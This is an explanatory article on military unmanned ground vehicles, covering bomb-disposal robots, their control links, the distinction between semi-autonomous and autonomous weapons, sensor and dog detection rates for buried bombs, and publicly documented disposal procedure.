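# Military robots for roadside bombs, checkpoints and armed reconnaissance

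## What these robots are and how people control them

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, drives on land with nobody aboard. A distant operator steers it, software does, or the two share the work. Armies have tried such machines since the 1930s, but they first relied on large numbers of reusable ones in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. The threat there was improvised explosive devices (IEDs), which are home-made or adapted bombs, and above all roadside bombs, which are IEDs placed to hit passing traffic or patrols. Technicians in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military trade of finding and identifying bombs and munitions and making them safe, wanted a machine that could approach a suspect object in their place. Some armies later put guns on the same kind of machine for guard duty and for armed reconnaissance, which means searching for the enemy with a force or machine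 that can also attack what it finds.

### The parts of a bomb-disposal robot

Two American designs are typical. Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company that now belongs to the British firm QinetiQ, built the TALON. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, built the smaller PackBot, which Teledyne FLIR now sells.

The TALON and the PackBot both run on tracks, which grip better than wheels on rubble and stairs. According to its maker, QinetiQ, the current TALON can climb a 43-degree staircase and get over 38 cm of snow or debris (*TALON Multi-Mission EOD Robot*). The PackBot also has flippers, short swinging arms that help it climb steps. By 2007 it could right itself after a fall and keep rolling, according to *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018), written for the US Army.

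A jointed arm on top of the robot ends in a gripper, a claw that can rotate without limit. The arm can lift less when extended, because a load held farther out puts more strain on the joints. The early PackBot's two-metre arm could lift 4.5 kg at full stretch and about 14 kg close to the body, according to the *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011) from the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which bought ground robots for the US Army and Marine Corps. The present model lifts up to 20 kg, according to Teledyne FLIR's *PackBot 510*. Heavier loads need a much bigger robot. The one in AeroVironment's *tEODorEVO Datasheet* (2025) can lift 100 kg, but it weighs 383 kg and moves at about half walking pace.

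The operator sees only what the cameras send back. A TALON can carry up to seven cameras, according to Army Technology's *TALON Tracked Military Robot*. These include one on the gripper for close work, one at the elbow, one at the rear, and a zoom camera for studying an object from a distance. Some robots carry little besides a camera. The MARCbot, a small wheeled robot that US patrols used to inspect suspect objects, has no gripper.

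The controls have become much smaller. The TALON's original control unit was a 15 kg water-resistant box with joysticks and a screen that could show four pictures at once. PackBot operators started with a 19 kg suitcase controller, then moved to a rugged computer weighing about 6 kg. They now use a touchscreen tablet that lets one person switch between several robots.

The control link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands from the control unit to the robot and pictures back. Older robots often used separate radios for commands, video and an emergency stop. Newer ones can put commands and video into a single digital stream. Where radio will not work, or where the team does not want to transmit, the robot can trail a fibre-optic cable instead. If the link fails, a robot without its own navigation software stops, and the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office warned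 that a soldier might then have to walk into danger to restore contact.

Much of the equipment that makes a robot a bomb-disposal robot is added to a chassis that can serve other purposes. In 2009 the Marine Corps used two kinds of PackBot, whose chassis Miller described as essentially identical in *USMC Ground Robotics Current and Desired Future Capabilities*. The version for ordinary troops could observe and report. The explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) version had a different arm and control unit, and a built-in firing circuit for setting off disposal tools. Engineers had already used the same modularity to mount a machine gun on another robot, the TALON, in a version called SWORDS.

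The table shows one version of each robot, with numbers from the makers and US military offices. The running time of battery-powered robots depends heavily on the job.

| Robot | Weight | Top speed | Running time | Radio range with a clear line of sight | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARCbot IV-N | 16 kg | 8 km/h | 4 hours | up to 300 m (earlier MARCbot) | Robotic Systems Joint Project Office; range from Miller |
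| PackBot 510 | 24 kg | 9 km/h | 3 to 4 hours | up to 1,000 m | Robotic Systems Joint Project Office; range from Miller |
| TALON, current model | 76 kg | 8 km/h | 4 to 6 hours | over 800 m | QinetiQ |

A robot's weight depends on its version and fittings. Miller listed the TALON at 52 kg in 2009, while the Joint Project Office put the models it managed in 2011 at 73 to 76 kg. Range figures usually assume that nothing stands between the antennas, but a commander in a town needs to know the range without line of sight. L3Harris' *T4 Robotic System* (2026) is unusual in giving both: more than 1,000 metres with line of sight and "200+" metres without it.

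Miller put the price of a PackBot at $156,060 and a TALON at $155,060. A MARCbot cost $19,000, about an eighth as much, which suggests that much of the price of the larger robots comes from the arm, tools and electronics. The BomBot was cheaper still, at $31,212 for a kit of six with two transmitters. It was a radio-controlled, toy-like truck that could drop a charge beside a bomb, and the Marines were prepared to lose it. A remote-controlled loader for dealing with car bombs cost $654,023.

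### Who drives and who fires

Teleoperation is continuous remote control by a person who sees through the robot's cameras. The operator commands every turn of the tracks and every movement of the arm. Operators did nearly all the disposal work in Iraq and Afghanistan this way. Teleoperation can include a little automation while the operator stays in charge. For example, AeroVironment offers pre-programmed motion sequences that let an operator start a whole movement with one command instead of working each joint.

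In supervised driving, software steers while a person watches, ready to take over. The US Army's Autonomous Navigation System, a package of sensors and software planned for several vehicles, would have let a vehicle follow a set route, trail a leader, be steered by a person with the software's help, or revert to plain teleoperation. A laser scanner and other imaging sensors would detect obstacles and people, with radar for use in rain, smoke and fog, and satellite and inertial navigation would fix the vehicle's position. The Army wanted the system for remote areas with difficult terrain but cancelled it in 2011, according to *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

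Software can also help aim the weapon. In one arrangement, a person picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the gun pointed at it, correcting for the movement of the target and the vehicle, until the person fires. US policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

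That line is less clear in practice. If the software proposes a target and the operator has two seconds to agree, a person has formally selected the target but may have exercised very little judgment. Lawyers and diplomats therefore talk about human control of force, meaning a person's real ability to decide on, limit and stop an attack. Official texts word it differently, and governments dispute the wording.

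An army can automate driving and firing separately. A robot might cross several kilometres of country by itself but carry a gun that only a person can fire, while a gun turret bolted to a wall might choose its own targets. The word "autonomous" in a brochure can refer to either function, so it is of little use to a buyer unless the seller explains which.

The Army's plans for a 2.5-ton robotic vehicle illustrate the separation. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office described one variant with a machine gun and Javelin anti-tank missiles, and another with an arm and sensors for dealing with IEDs. Both were to carry the same Autonomous Navigation System. This system could supply position data to support targeting, but the operating modes the office listed for it were all ways of driving. GAO recorded that the vehicle was also cancelled in 2011, so nobody learned how the combination would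 have worked in the field.

Jamming that cuts the control link also affects navigation and firing differently. A robot with its own navigation software may carry on to the next point on its route, while a gun that needs a person's command cannot fire. This helps prevent unintended attacks, but it can also leave a unit under fire without a weapon it relies on, which gives armies a motive to automate firing as well.

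The technology overlaps somewhat, though. The Joint Project Office's list of what self-driving robots would have to recognise included combatants and non-combatants as well as vehicles, roads and road markings. Software that picks out people so that a vehicle can avoid them could also feed a gunsight. Keeping driving separate from aiming depends on how engineers connect the parts and what commanders allow, and an overseer has to check both.

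The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, however much of the aiming they leave to software. Three of its rules matter most for an armed robot:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
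- **Precautions in attack:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one or that the harm would be excessive.

### From the teletank to Iraq

Armed ground robots appeared about forty years before bomb-disposal robots. In the 1930s the Soviet Union built teletanks, uncrewed tanks that a crew in a second tank steered by radio from 500 to 1,500 metres away. They carried machine guns and flamethrowers. The Red Army used some against Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40 and had at least two battalions of them when Germany invaded in 1941, but they never became common.

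Germany's Goliath, which appeared in 1942, was a tracked demolition charge just over half a metre high. An operator drove it up to a tank or bunker and detonated it, so each one could be used only once. According to HistoryNet, the operator used a joystick box connected to the Goliath by a cable about 650 metres long, with two strands for steering and one for detonation. Germany built 7,564 Goliaths. Military History Matters' *Back to the drawing board* describes them as slow, expensive and thinly armoured, with a cable that an enemy could cut, but credits them with encouraging post-war work on remote-controlled vehicles.

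The direct ancestor of the TALON and PackBot came from Northern Ireland. When the British Army deployed there in 1969, one or two members of a bomb-disposal team handled the device, much as in the nineteenth century. Twenty team members died during the campaign, most of them in the early 1970s, according to *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis. In 1972, at the teams' request, engineers built a remote-controlled vehicle based on a powered three-wheeled garden wheelbarrow. The RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7* explains that the name Wheelbarrow stuck even though tracks soon replaced the wheels.

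Soldiers first planned to use the robot to drag a car bomb to a safer place and let it explode there, according to the trade magazine Intersec (2018). They soon mounted disposal tools on it so that an operator could render a bomb safe (stop it from functioning rather than blow it up in place) without first walking up to it. Other countries bought the design. By 1978 New Zealand's forces had about nine, at a total cost of $154,000, and Mentiplay's *Purchase of robots 'insurance premium'* described a small tracked vehicle with trailing wires, closed-circuit television and grappling arms, most of which a modern technician would recognise.

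The Cranfield thesis attributes the fall in deaths among British teams more to changes in thinking than to the Wheelbarrow. After each fatal incident, the army worked out what had gone wrong and turned the lessons into principles and rules for approaching a bomb. The robot and the new rules arrived in the same years, so the casualty figures alone don't show how much each contributed. Still, the thesis gives good reason to judge a disposal robot together with the procedures around it.

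*An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense* (McMillan and McPhee, 2014) traces American interest in ground robots to the 1990–91 Gulf War, where troops watched unmanned aircraft at work and saw a use for something similar on the ground. The PackBot began in 1998 as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. US forces took the TALON to Bosnia in 2000 to move and dispose of live grenades. PackBots reached Afghanistan in 2002, where soldiers used them to look round corners and into caves. Claims about which robot came first partly reflect marketing. QinetiQ calls the TALON the first military robot in active combat in both Afghanistan and Iraq, while Aylward calls the PackBot the first ground robot in wide use.

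Then roadside bombs multiplied and the military rushed to buy more robots. The number rose from about 150 in 2004 to nearly 5,000 in the two countries by April 2007, according to a press count cited by Defense Industry Daily. The Army bought whatever met the immediate need. In October 2017, Bryan McVeigh, its project manager for such equipment, announced a contract for a new medium-size robot. Aylward reports him saying that the earlier approach had been right for the mission, but that the robots often had a single capability and ran on expensive proprietary software. They also had different controls, so a soldier who had learned one robot's controls and how much clutter it could drive through might have to start again after moving to a unit with another model. By 2018 the Army planned to replace much of the collection with three basic types, small, medium and large, with common software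 standards so that new tools would fit old machines.

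## Finding a roadside bomb

In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops usually sent a robot only after someone suspected a bomb. Joseph Dyer, then iRobot's chief operating officer, described the routine in 2010 in Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* Troops heard about a device or came across one, then called specialists, who could send a robot to film it while they stayed out of range of the blast. At first, the specialists often had no robot to send. According to HistoryNet, there were 18 disposal robots in Iraq in autumn 2003, and only six worked.

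### What raises the suspicion

Route-clearance teams drive a road in heavily armoured vehicles to find bombs before other traffic uses it. KPBS (2006) reported that US Army engineers doing this at night in Iraq made many of their finds because a soldier remembered where a pile of roadside rubbish had been the last time. An object's appearance was a poor guide. In HeraldNet's *Teams sniff out roadside bombs*, a sergeant listed dirt, road signs, gravel, vegetable carts and dead dogs among the things that had concealed bombs.

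A search could also begin from the air. LAist's *Battle Against IEDs Spreads From Iraq To Afghanistan* describes crews aboard aircraft noticing something odd and the military then sending a drone for a closer look. The military was mainly looking for the people planting bombs, and it often sent attack helicopters next.

These methods together found about half the bombs. Lieutenant General Michael Oates, who ran the Pentagon's counter-IED agency, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), said that rate had held in both countries since 2004, although the agency had spent nearly $9.5 billion on detection since fiscal 2006 (Pellerin, 2010, *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight*). The bombs also changed over those years, so the spending may still have helped. Foot patrols with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog did best, sometimes finding 80%, but they ran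 the greatest risk because they had to work close to the bombs.

Oates compared patrols that worked in different places, so his figures can't show how much of the gain came from the dog. They do explain the appeal of a robot, which can get as close as a foot patrol without a person being there. But a year later, Wyoming Public Media (2011) still reported that the best tool for finding IEDs was a well-trained soldier's eyes.

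### The MARCbot

Before 2005 an ordinary patrol that found a suspicious object could either wait for a disposal team, possibly for hours on a dangerous road, or have somebody walk up and look. The MARCbot, which looks like a toy truck with a camera on a mast, let the patrol inspect the object from a distance. The Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which buys equipment quickly for troops in the field, developed the robot with Exponent, a Californian engineering consultancy. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2005) traces the technology to hobby radio-controlled cars and says that the Army first meant the robot for looking into houses and around corners. Soldiers mostly wanted it for roadside bombs.

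*TINY ROBOT CARRIES BIG RESPONSIBILITY IN IRAQ* (Clifton, 2005), an Army public affairs story, quotes Second Lieutenant Brian Duncan, a platoon leader in an engineer battalion, on how he used the MARCbot. A suspicious bag might lie 60 metres from the road and hold a bomb or a small weapons cache. A vehicle that drove over to it could get stuck or hit an anti-personnel mine. The MARCbot could reach the bag, and it could also inspect drainage ditches and the space under crosswalks, which a vehicle could not. If the bag was harmless, the disposal team did not have to come. Exponent's engineer told Clifton that the robot had a higher success rate than products tested outside Iraq, but he gave no figure.

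The MARCbot had no gripper, so it could only show the patrol an object on camera. A picture of a closed bag might not reveal whether it held a bomb, and the patrol then still had to call the bomb disposal specialists.

The MARCbot was cheap enough to lose. Defense Industry Daily's *Mighty Mites* quotes an advocate who was proud to have seen soldiers bring back MARCbots wrecked by bombs. Recorded prices vary widely, however. The same article gives about $5,000 each for 330 robots in August 2005, while StrategyPage put the price that month at $8,000. A contract in May 2006 paid $9.7 million for 215 robots with spare parts and components, or about $45,000 per robot. By 2009 Miller's list price was $19,000. Spares account for some of the difference, and improvements may account for more. According to NASA's *Robots Save Soldiers' Lives Overseas (MarcBot)*, the agency's engineers gave the robot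 a digital camera, encrypted its controls and video, and extended its range.

The idea of giving inspection robots to ordinary troops outlasted the cheap version. In 2012 a supply brigade in Afghanistan was issuing its convoys PackBots, which cost about $180,000 each. *Robots to help TF Muleskinner Soldiers counter IED threat* (Thatcher, 2012) quotes an officer saying they were for things that were "suspect but not suspicious enough to request explosive ordnance disposal". Such robots can save a commander from waiting for specialists, but training the operators takes time. They needed at least 20 hours of instruction, by day and by night, and then had to take a five-hour test. The brigade had six robots and was expecting twelve more, but nobody had yet passed the test, although one battalion was already using PackBots on missions.

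### What each sensor responds to

A robot's camera helps once somebody knows where to point it. Finding a bomb that nobody has noticed is harder, and most public measurements of how well sensors do it come from work on landmines. Factories make thousands of identical mines, but an IED can look like almost anything, so good results on mines probably overstate how well a sensor would find IEDs.

*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) reports the broadest recent comparison of detection methods, which took place in Pawnee, Oklahoma. The Demining Research Community, a non-profit, had planted about 150 mines and other munitions there at varying depths. Between June 2023 and June 2024, teams from five universities and two companies surveyed the site with drones, handheld detectors and a radar on a cart.

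**Cameras** record reflected light, so they show only what lies on the surface. In Oklahoma, ordinary colour cameras on drones picked up 94.8% of surface items, the best result of any sensor for such items. But only 45.4% of the targets were distinctive enough for an analyst to tell them from everything else. Stones, shadows and litter cause false alarms, and plants hide real targets. Baur's doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, presents a model that uses the height and density of vegetation to predict how many objects software will miss, which could help a team choose the season for a search.

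**Metal detectors** create a changing magnetic field that sets up small currents in nearby metal, then detect the field those currents produce. Magnetometers, which measure distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, respond only to iron and similar metals. In Oklahoma, handheld versions of both found more than 95% of the iron and steel items and fewer than 10% of the plastic ones. Any nail or can will set off a metal detector, and mineral-rich soil may too.

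**Ground-penetrating radar** sends pulses into the ground and records the echoes from places where the material changes. It can therefore detect plastic as well as metal, but it also picks up rocks and roots. In the Oklahoma tests, it was the only sensor that could find buried plastic items. A radar on a cart found 55.6% of them, and a radar under a drone found 18.2%. The radars were different models tested on different plots, so the drone's height may not explain the whole difference. The results still suggest that a ground robot is better suited to carrying radar because it can hold the antenna close to the soil.

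The US Army paid for a much larger radar trial, described in *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (Malof, Reichman and colleagues, 2018). This trial was also closer to route clearance because some of the targets were improvised. A vehicle with a row of antennas across its front made 90 passes over 13 lanes at two American sites, one temperate and one arid. The lanes held 659 buried targets, and the vehicle went over most of them several times, so it had 4,552 chances to find one.

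A fast program flagged suspicious spots as the vehicle moved, and slower programs then ranked those spots by how likely each was to be a threat. The fast program flagged 96% of the encounters with targets. The whole system could not detect more than that, because the slower programs examined only the flagged spots. Targets at unusual depths were much harder to detect. Four universities each supplied a ranking program, and multiplying the four scores worked better than using any one program alone.

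Malof and colleagues left out all false-alarm rates to protect a proprietary system. Without them, the 96% detection rate is hard for a buyer to use, because a machine could find every bomb by flagging every square metre of road.

**Thermal cameras** record the infrared radiation that objects give off. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) explains that they work on surface mines because the mines store heat in daylight. However, the contrast with the soil keeps changing. Gallagher and Oughton (2025) published 12,078 labelled colour and thermal images of 21 mine types in *AMLID*. They report that the usefulness of each kind of image depends on factors including the time of day, the season, the soil and the difference between air and ground temperature. Spectral cameras divide light into many narrow bands so that software can look for the signature of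 a particular plastic or paint. Like other cameras, they need a clear view of the object or of the ground it has disturbed.

**Chemical sensors** detect traces of explosive. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) rates them as very sensitive but complicated to use in real surroundings. One difficulty is that explosive residue is spread all over a battlefield. GICHD still considers smell the best available means of detection, which for now requires dogs.

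### How well dogs do

Dogs have limits too, and one unusually careful trial measured them. In *Environmental Determinants of Landmine Detection by Dogs* (2012), Sargisson, McLean and colleagues report testing 39 working mine dogs on a disused golf course near Kabul between October 2002 and July 2003. They laid 114 mines of eight types, at depths from the surface to 25 cm, and filmed each dog searching strips of 40 by 8 metres. Searching a strip took 42 minutes on average.

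The dogs found roughly 94% of the mines in October, after a long drought, and roughly 52% in June, after heavy spring rain. These percentages are approximate because they are converted from the study's score, a logarithm of the odds of finding a mine. False alarms also rose after the rain, because water had carried the scent of the mines along drainage channels and dogs signalled well away from the mines. Vegetation mattered almost as much as rain. The dogs found about two thirds of the mines where plants covered less than a quarter of the ground, and about one third where they covered more than three quarters.

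The researchers suspected that training was part of the problem, because dogs that had worked through a drought had little experience of wet soil. They recommended retraining and relicensing dogs when the weather turns unusual. An army would do well to recalibrate and recertify its sensors under the same conditions.

The dogs' 94% and the radar's 96% aren't directly comparable because they were scored differently. A dog got credit for signalling within two metres of a mine, while the radar had to be within 25 cm. Baur's thesis offers a fairer comparison because all the sensors searched the same field. Baur found that the traditional handheld metal detector was still the most effective way to find buried items, but unless a robot carries it, a person has to hold it right above the bomb.

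Military opinion on dogs changed. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the counter-IED agency under Oates's successor was playing down dogs and promoting sensors on aircraft and vehicles.

### Software on unfamiliar ground

Researchers have trained software to look through the images that drones and robots collect. It often does well on new pictures of places that appear in its training images, but a patrol also needs to know how well it works on roads that don't.

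In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of image-recognition software on pictures of inert or replica mines lying on grass and gravel in Italy, then tested them on pictures from the United States. Every version did worse on the American pictures, and making a model bigger did not reliably help. YOLOv12-Small, the most accurate on the Italian pictures, found 85% of the mines there but only 40% in the American ones, where more than half of its alarms were also wrong. RF-DETR-Large held up best, dropping from 81% to 68%, but it was about 18 times slower on the same processor, which matters for a small robot that has to carry its own computer.

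In an earlier drone experiment that Lekhak and colleagues review, accuracy fell in the same way, from 99.3% on partly familiar test images to 71.5% on wholly unfamiliar ones. Gallagher and Oughton's images cover four flying heights and two seasons, but Lekhak and colleagues point out that the images don't fully test how well a detector would work in an unfamiliar region.

The test data can also mislead. The original Italian and American picture set had the labels for its two mine types swapped in the American half. Correcting them raised the average score of five models on the American pictures from 10% to 35%, with no change to the software. A buyer should ask who checked the labels as well as where the pictures came from.

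Even the corrected figures are better than the software would achieve on a real road. The American set has 3,856 labelled mines in 4,436 pictures, or nearly one per picture, and only two types of mine, all lying on the surface. On a real route, almost no pictures would contain a bomb. Lekhak and colleagues conclude that the software can help people decide where to look first, but that nobody should rely on it alone to declare an area safe.

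### Why most alarms are false

When bombs are rare, even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) warns of a similar problem in spectral images from a drone, where a score of 0.989 can mislead because so few of the pixels belong to a mine.

Suppose a stretch of road has 10,000 objects beside it, and 10 of them are bombs. A sensor catches 90% of the bombs and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. It gives 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. If a robot takes 20 minutes to check each alarm, one robot would need about 70 hours to check them all.

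The next table keeps everything else in the example the same and changes only how often the sensor flags a harmless object.

| Harmless objects wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Robot-hours to check all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4% | 70 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% | 6 |

Cutting false alarms saves days of work and helps operators stay attentive. An operator who has checked 40 harmless bags in a row may not look at the next one carefully.

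False alarms can be far more common in practice than in the invented example. During demining in Cambodia from 1992 to 1998, only 90,000 of the 200 million items that detectors picked up, or about one in 2,200, were anti-personnel mines or explosives, according to RAND's *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003).

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to make the sensor less sensitive, but then it misses more bombs. Riggs, Chilaka and colleagues (2004) modified the US Army's standard handheld metal detector to tell mines from scrap and tested it on a blind grid. It correctly identified half the mines with almost no false alarms, but identifying more of them raised false alarms substantially. A second sensor can check the first one's alarms, though it may also dismiss real bombs. GICHD describes combining sensors as the current consensus. In the invented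 example, a second sensor that dismissed 90% of the false alarms would leave only 20, but if it also dismissed one in ten of the real bombs the first sensor detected, the pair would find about 8 bombs instead of 9.

A good tip avoids much of this trade-off. Suppose a shopkeeper points to a short stretch with 100 objects and one bomb. The same sensor would give about two false alarms, nearly a third of its alarms would be real, and a robot could check every alarm in about an hour. A soldier's memory for rubbish piles also narrowed the search to a few objects, which is one reason it could compete with expensive equipment.

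On average, the sensor misses one of the ten bombs. Any single one of the roughly 9,800 objects that raised no alarm is very unlikely to be a bomb, but a convoy drives past all of them, so if the sensor missed one, the convoy still passes a live bomb on a road the robots have finished checking. If each detection were independent of the others, the sensor would find all ten bombs about 35% of the time and miss two or more about 26% of the time. In practice the misses may well cluster, because rain or thick vegetation affects a whole stretch of road at once, as it did for the dogs near Kabul.

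## Disabling a bomb from a distance

Armies keep their detailed methods for dealing with a suspected bomb secret, because bombers could use them to target disposal teams, but the general order of work is public. The United Nations (2018) set it out in standards for the disposal teams that serve its peacekeeping missions or work for it under contract. The teams' first aim is always to protect life. Their other aims are to protect property, get traffic or daily life going again, and recover parts and information, and the order of these can change with the situation.

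### Cordon, approach and inspection

Police or soldiers first move people out of the danger area and post sentries around it. The disposal operator advises them how far away people must be, which depends on the likely size of the bomb and what stands near it, such as fuel tanks or glass-fronted buildings. Evacuation routes must not take people past the device. Nobody may work on the bomb until the cordon and evacuation are complete, and work stops if anyone enters the area. If people cannot leave, the team has to take protective measures instead.

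The cordon also closes the road and holds soldiers in one place, where the United Nations warns they may come under attack from gunmen, mortars or suicide bombers. Spending longer on the bomb prolongs that exposure, so a slow, careful method is not always the safest for everyone present.

The team must wait a set period before anyone approaches on foot, and may shorten the wait only in an emergency. The rule applies to people, so a robot can take a first look during the wait. By 2006 sending a robot first was standard procedure in Iraq, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007). Each American team had two portable robots, one of them a spare, and one member usually drove. Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, the Marine who managed the military's robot repair facility, said in AFCEA's *Robots Take the Heat* that the operator could work from several hundred yards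 away.

The robot's cameras show the operator the object and its surroundings. Its claw can undo a latch or open a car door for a better view, and a well-equipped team can also X-ray a closed container. The operator questions whoever found the object and considers who the bomber meant to hit. United Nations operators then have to work out the most dangerous, the best and the most likely result of each plan. Ideally, they also have a second plan ready in case the first fails.

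During inspection, the operator may mistake a bomb for rubbish, and the next convoy may set it off. False alarms are common and keep the cordon in place unnecessarily. Judging distance on a flat screen is also hard, and the Joint Project Office listed depth perception among its unsolved problems in 2007.

### Render safe or blow in place

The operator now has to choose between rendering the bomb safe and blowing it up where it lies. The United Nations prefers rendering it safe, normally by disruption, which means breaking the bomb apart before it can function. If this works, nearby houses and the road survive, and investigators get parts that show how the bomb worked and can help them find whoever supplied it. Pellerin reports that the Pentagon spent $5.4 billion on attacking bomb-making networks between fiscal 2006 and 2010.

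Rendering a bomb safe takes skill and often time. The attempt can set the bomb off, so the cordon has to be wide enough for a full explosion. Disruption can also leave live explosive or other dangerous parts behind, so the team can't assume the site is safe once the bomb has come apart.

Blowing the bomb up in place is simpler. A robot can carry a charge to it and leave, and the team doesn't need to understand exactly how the bomb works. This suits an isolated road or a patrol under fire, but it is much less suitable for a street of occupied homes, because the bomb still does its damage, even though the team chooses when. The blast also destroys most of the evidence, and an incomplete detonation can scatter explosive that somebody then has to find.

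Whether a bomb is blown up in place may depend on who is present. The United Nations' basic teams mainly destroy bombs in place, while more advanced teams handle buildings and urgent calls. In *Engineers team up with robot at NTC to clear IEDs* (Bague, 2009), an American engineer platoon sergeant training for Iraq explained that his unit could use its TALON robot to blow up a bomb in place, depending on the size and number of the devices. US rules for ordinary munitions are tighter. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Explosive Ordnance*, which does not cover IEDs, allows army engineers to blow up only limited types of known, single munitions and leaves rendering munitions safe to EOD units.

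A commander who presses for the road to reopen is therefore often asking the team, in effect, to blow up the bomb where it lies. That may get the convoy moving an hour sooner but destroy somebody's house, or the evidence that would have led to the bomber. Afterwards, an overseer should ask whether the team had a robot and the training to deal with the bomb any other way.

With every method, the robot carries the tool or charge to the bomb, and the operator warns the cordon to stay under cover before firing it. Bogosh described teams sometimes using a robot as a "kamikaze" that blew up along with the bomb, since every robot was expendable, unlike the team.

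### The second bomb and the walk to the first

The task continues after a bomb explodes or the team disrupts it. Bombers watched how teams worked, and Bogosh said some had learned to put a second bomb where a team was likely to stop. The team has to check its own position on arrival and search around the first device before letting anyone near it.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) includes an operator's account from Iraq in 2007 that shows why a robot helps with this work. A TALON nicknamed Gordon was searching a junction for a buried bomb when one exploded about three metres away. The robot still worked, so the team kept searching with it. A second bomb on the other side of the road flipped it over, and seven bullets hit its underside in the gunfight that followed. Repairs took three days. Soon after the robot returned to work, booby traps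 at the gate of a house destroyed it.

Some bombs lie where a robot can't go. The Joint Project Office reported that teams in Iraq in 2006 used bomb suits only when the terrain stopped the robot. Even then, a technician who walks up to a bomb can work semi-remotely, setting up equipment beside it and moving away before using the equipment, instead of taking the bomb apart by hand.

The United Nations allows technicians to render a bomb safe by hand only after every other method has failed. Only one person may be in the danger area, for as short a time as possible, and must return to remote methods as soon as they are practicable. Humanitarian mine clearance has a stricter rule. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* quotes the international standard that technicians should not neutralise bombs by hand, though they may still walk up to one. Humanitarian teams can usually close an area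 and come back later with better equipment, but a soldier may have to decide whether to approach a bomb because a wounded colleague is lying beside it.

The sentries stay in place until the team has recorded or collected all the parts and its leader has declared them safe, though the cordon can shrink as the danger decreases. If investigators want the parts, an advanced operator must first confirm that they are safe to handle and move. Removing the sentries as soon as the bomb is in pieces would expose investigators and returning residents to anything still live.

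### How many robots and how many bombs

The American fleet grew from 22 robots in 2003, all in Afghanistan, to 1,800 in 2005, 4,000 in 2006 and about 5,000 in 2007, according to a Joint Project Office briefing that year. More than 6,000 had been sent to the two wars by the time of the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), and the 2011 roadmap put the number used in action at about 8,000.

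These later totals are cumulative, so they include robots that bombs had destroyed or that units had sent home. The number in use at any one time was much smaller. In October 2011 the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office listed about 2,900 robots in combat, including some 1,100 PackBots, 1,000 TALONs and 350 MARCbots.

In May 2008, QinetiQ North America announced that it had deployed its 2,000th TALON, 13 months after reaching 1,000 (*2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed*, 2008). iRobot delivered its 3,000th PackBot in February 2010, according to UPI's *iRobot marks PackBot delivery milestone*. A month later, Macmillan's *The Hurt Blocker* (2010) reported that about 3,000 TALONs had been sent to Iraq, at $100,000 each. These figures show how fast the military was buying robots, but little about what the robots did once they arrived.

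The Pentagon and the robots' makers counted missions and bombs. The table lists figures from the Joint Project Office, the 2011 roadmap, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, QinetiQ North America (2013) and Mobility Engineering's *The Evolution of Tactical Robots*.

| Place and period | Number | What it refers to | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan and Iraq, to October 2006 | over 11,000 | IED "situations" that robots responded to | Department of Defense, 2007–2032 roadmap |
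| Iraq, 2006 | 11,100 | IEDs found and cleared, in 30,000 robot missions | Robotic Systems Joint Project Office |
| Afghanistan and Iraq, to September 2010 | over 11,000 | IEDs that disposal teams detected and defeated with robots; all robots had done over 125,000 missions | Department of Defense, 2011 roadmap |
| Iraq, announced in 2013 | over 30,000 | IEDs defeated by TALONs | QinetiQ North America |
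| Afghanistan and Iraq, a later claim | more than 50,000 | IEDs destroyed with TALONs | Mobility Engineering |

The three figures near 11,000 are inconsistent. If robots helped clear 11,100 bombs in Iraq in 2006 alone, the total for both wars almost four years later must have been far higher. The 2011 roadmap may have put an old bomb count beside a new mission count. The wording also differs, and responding to a situation is not always the same as clearing a bomb, because the suspicious object may turn out to be a bag of rubbish.

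In Iraq in 2006, 37% of missions ended with a bomb found and cleared. At that rate, 125,000 missions would have cleared about 46,000 bombs, more than four times the roadmap's number and close to the higher of the two TALON claims. That calculation assumes that one year in one country was typical, which nobody has shown. The estimates range from 11,000 to over 50,000.

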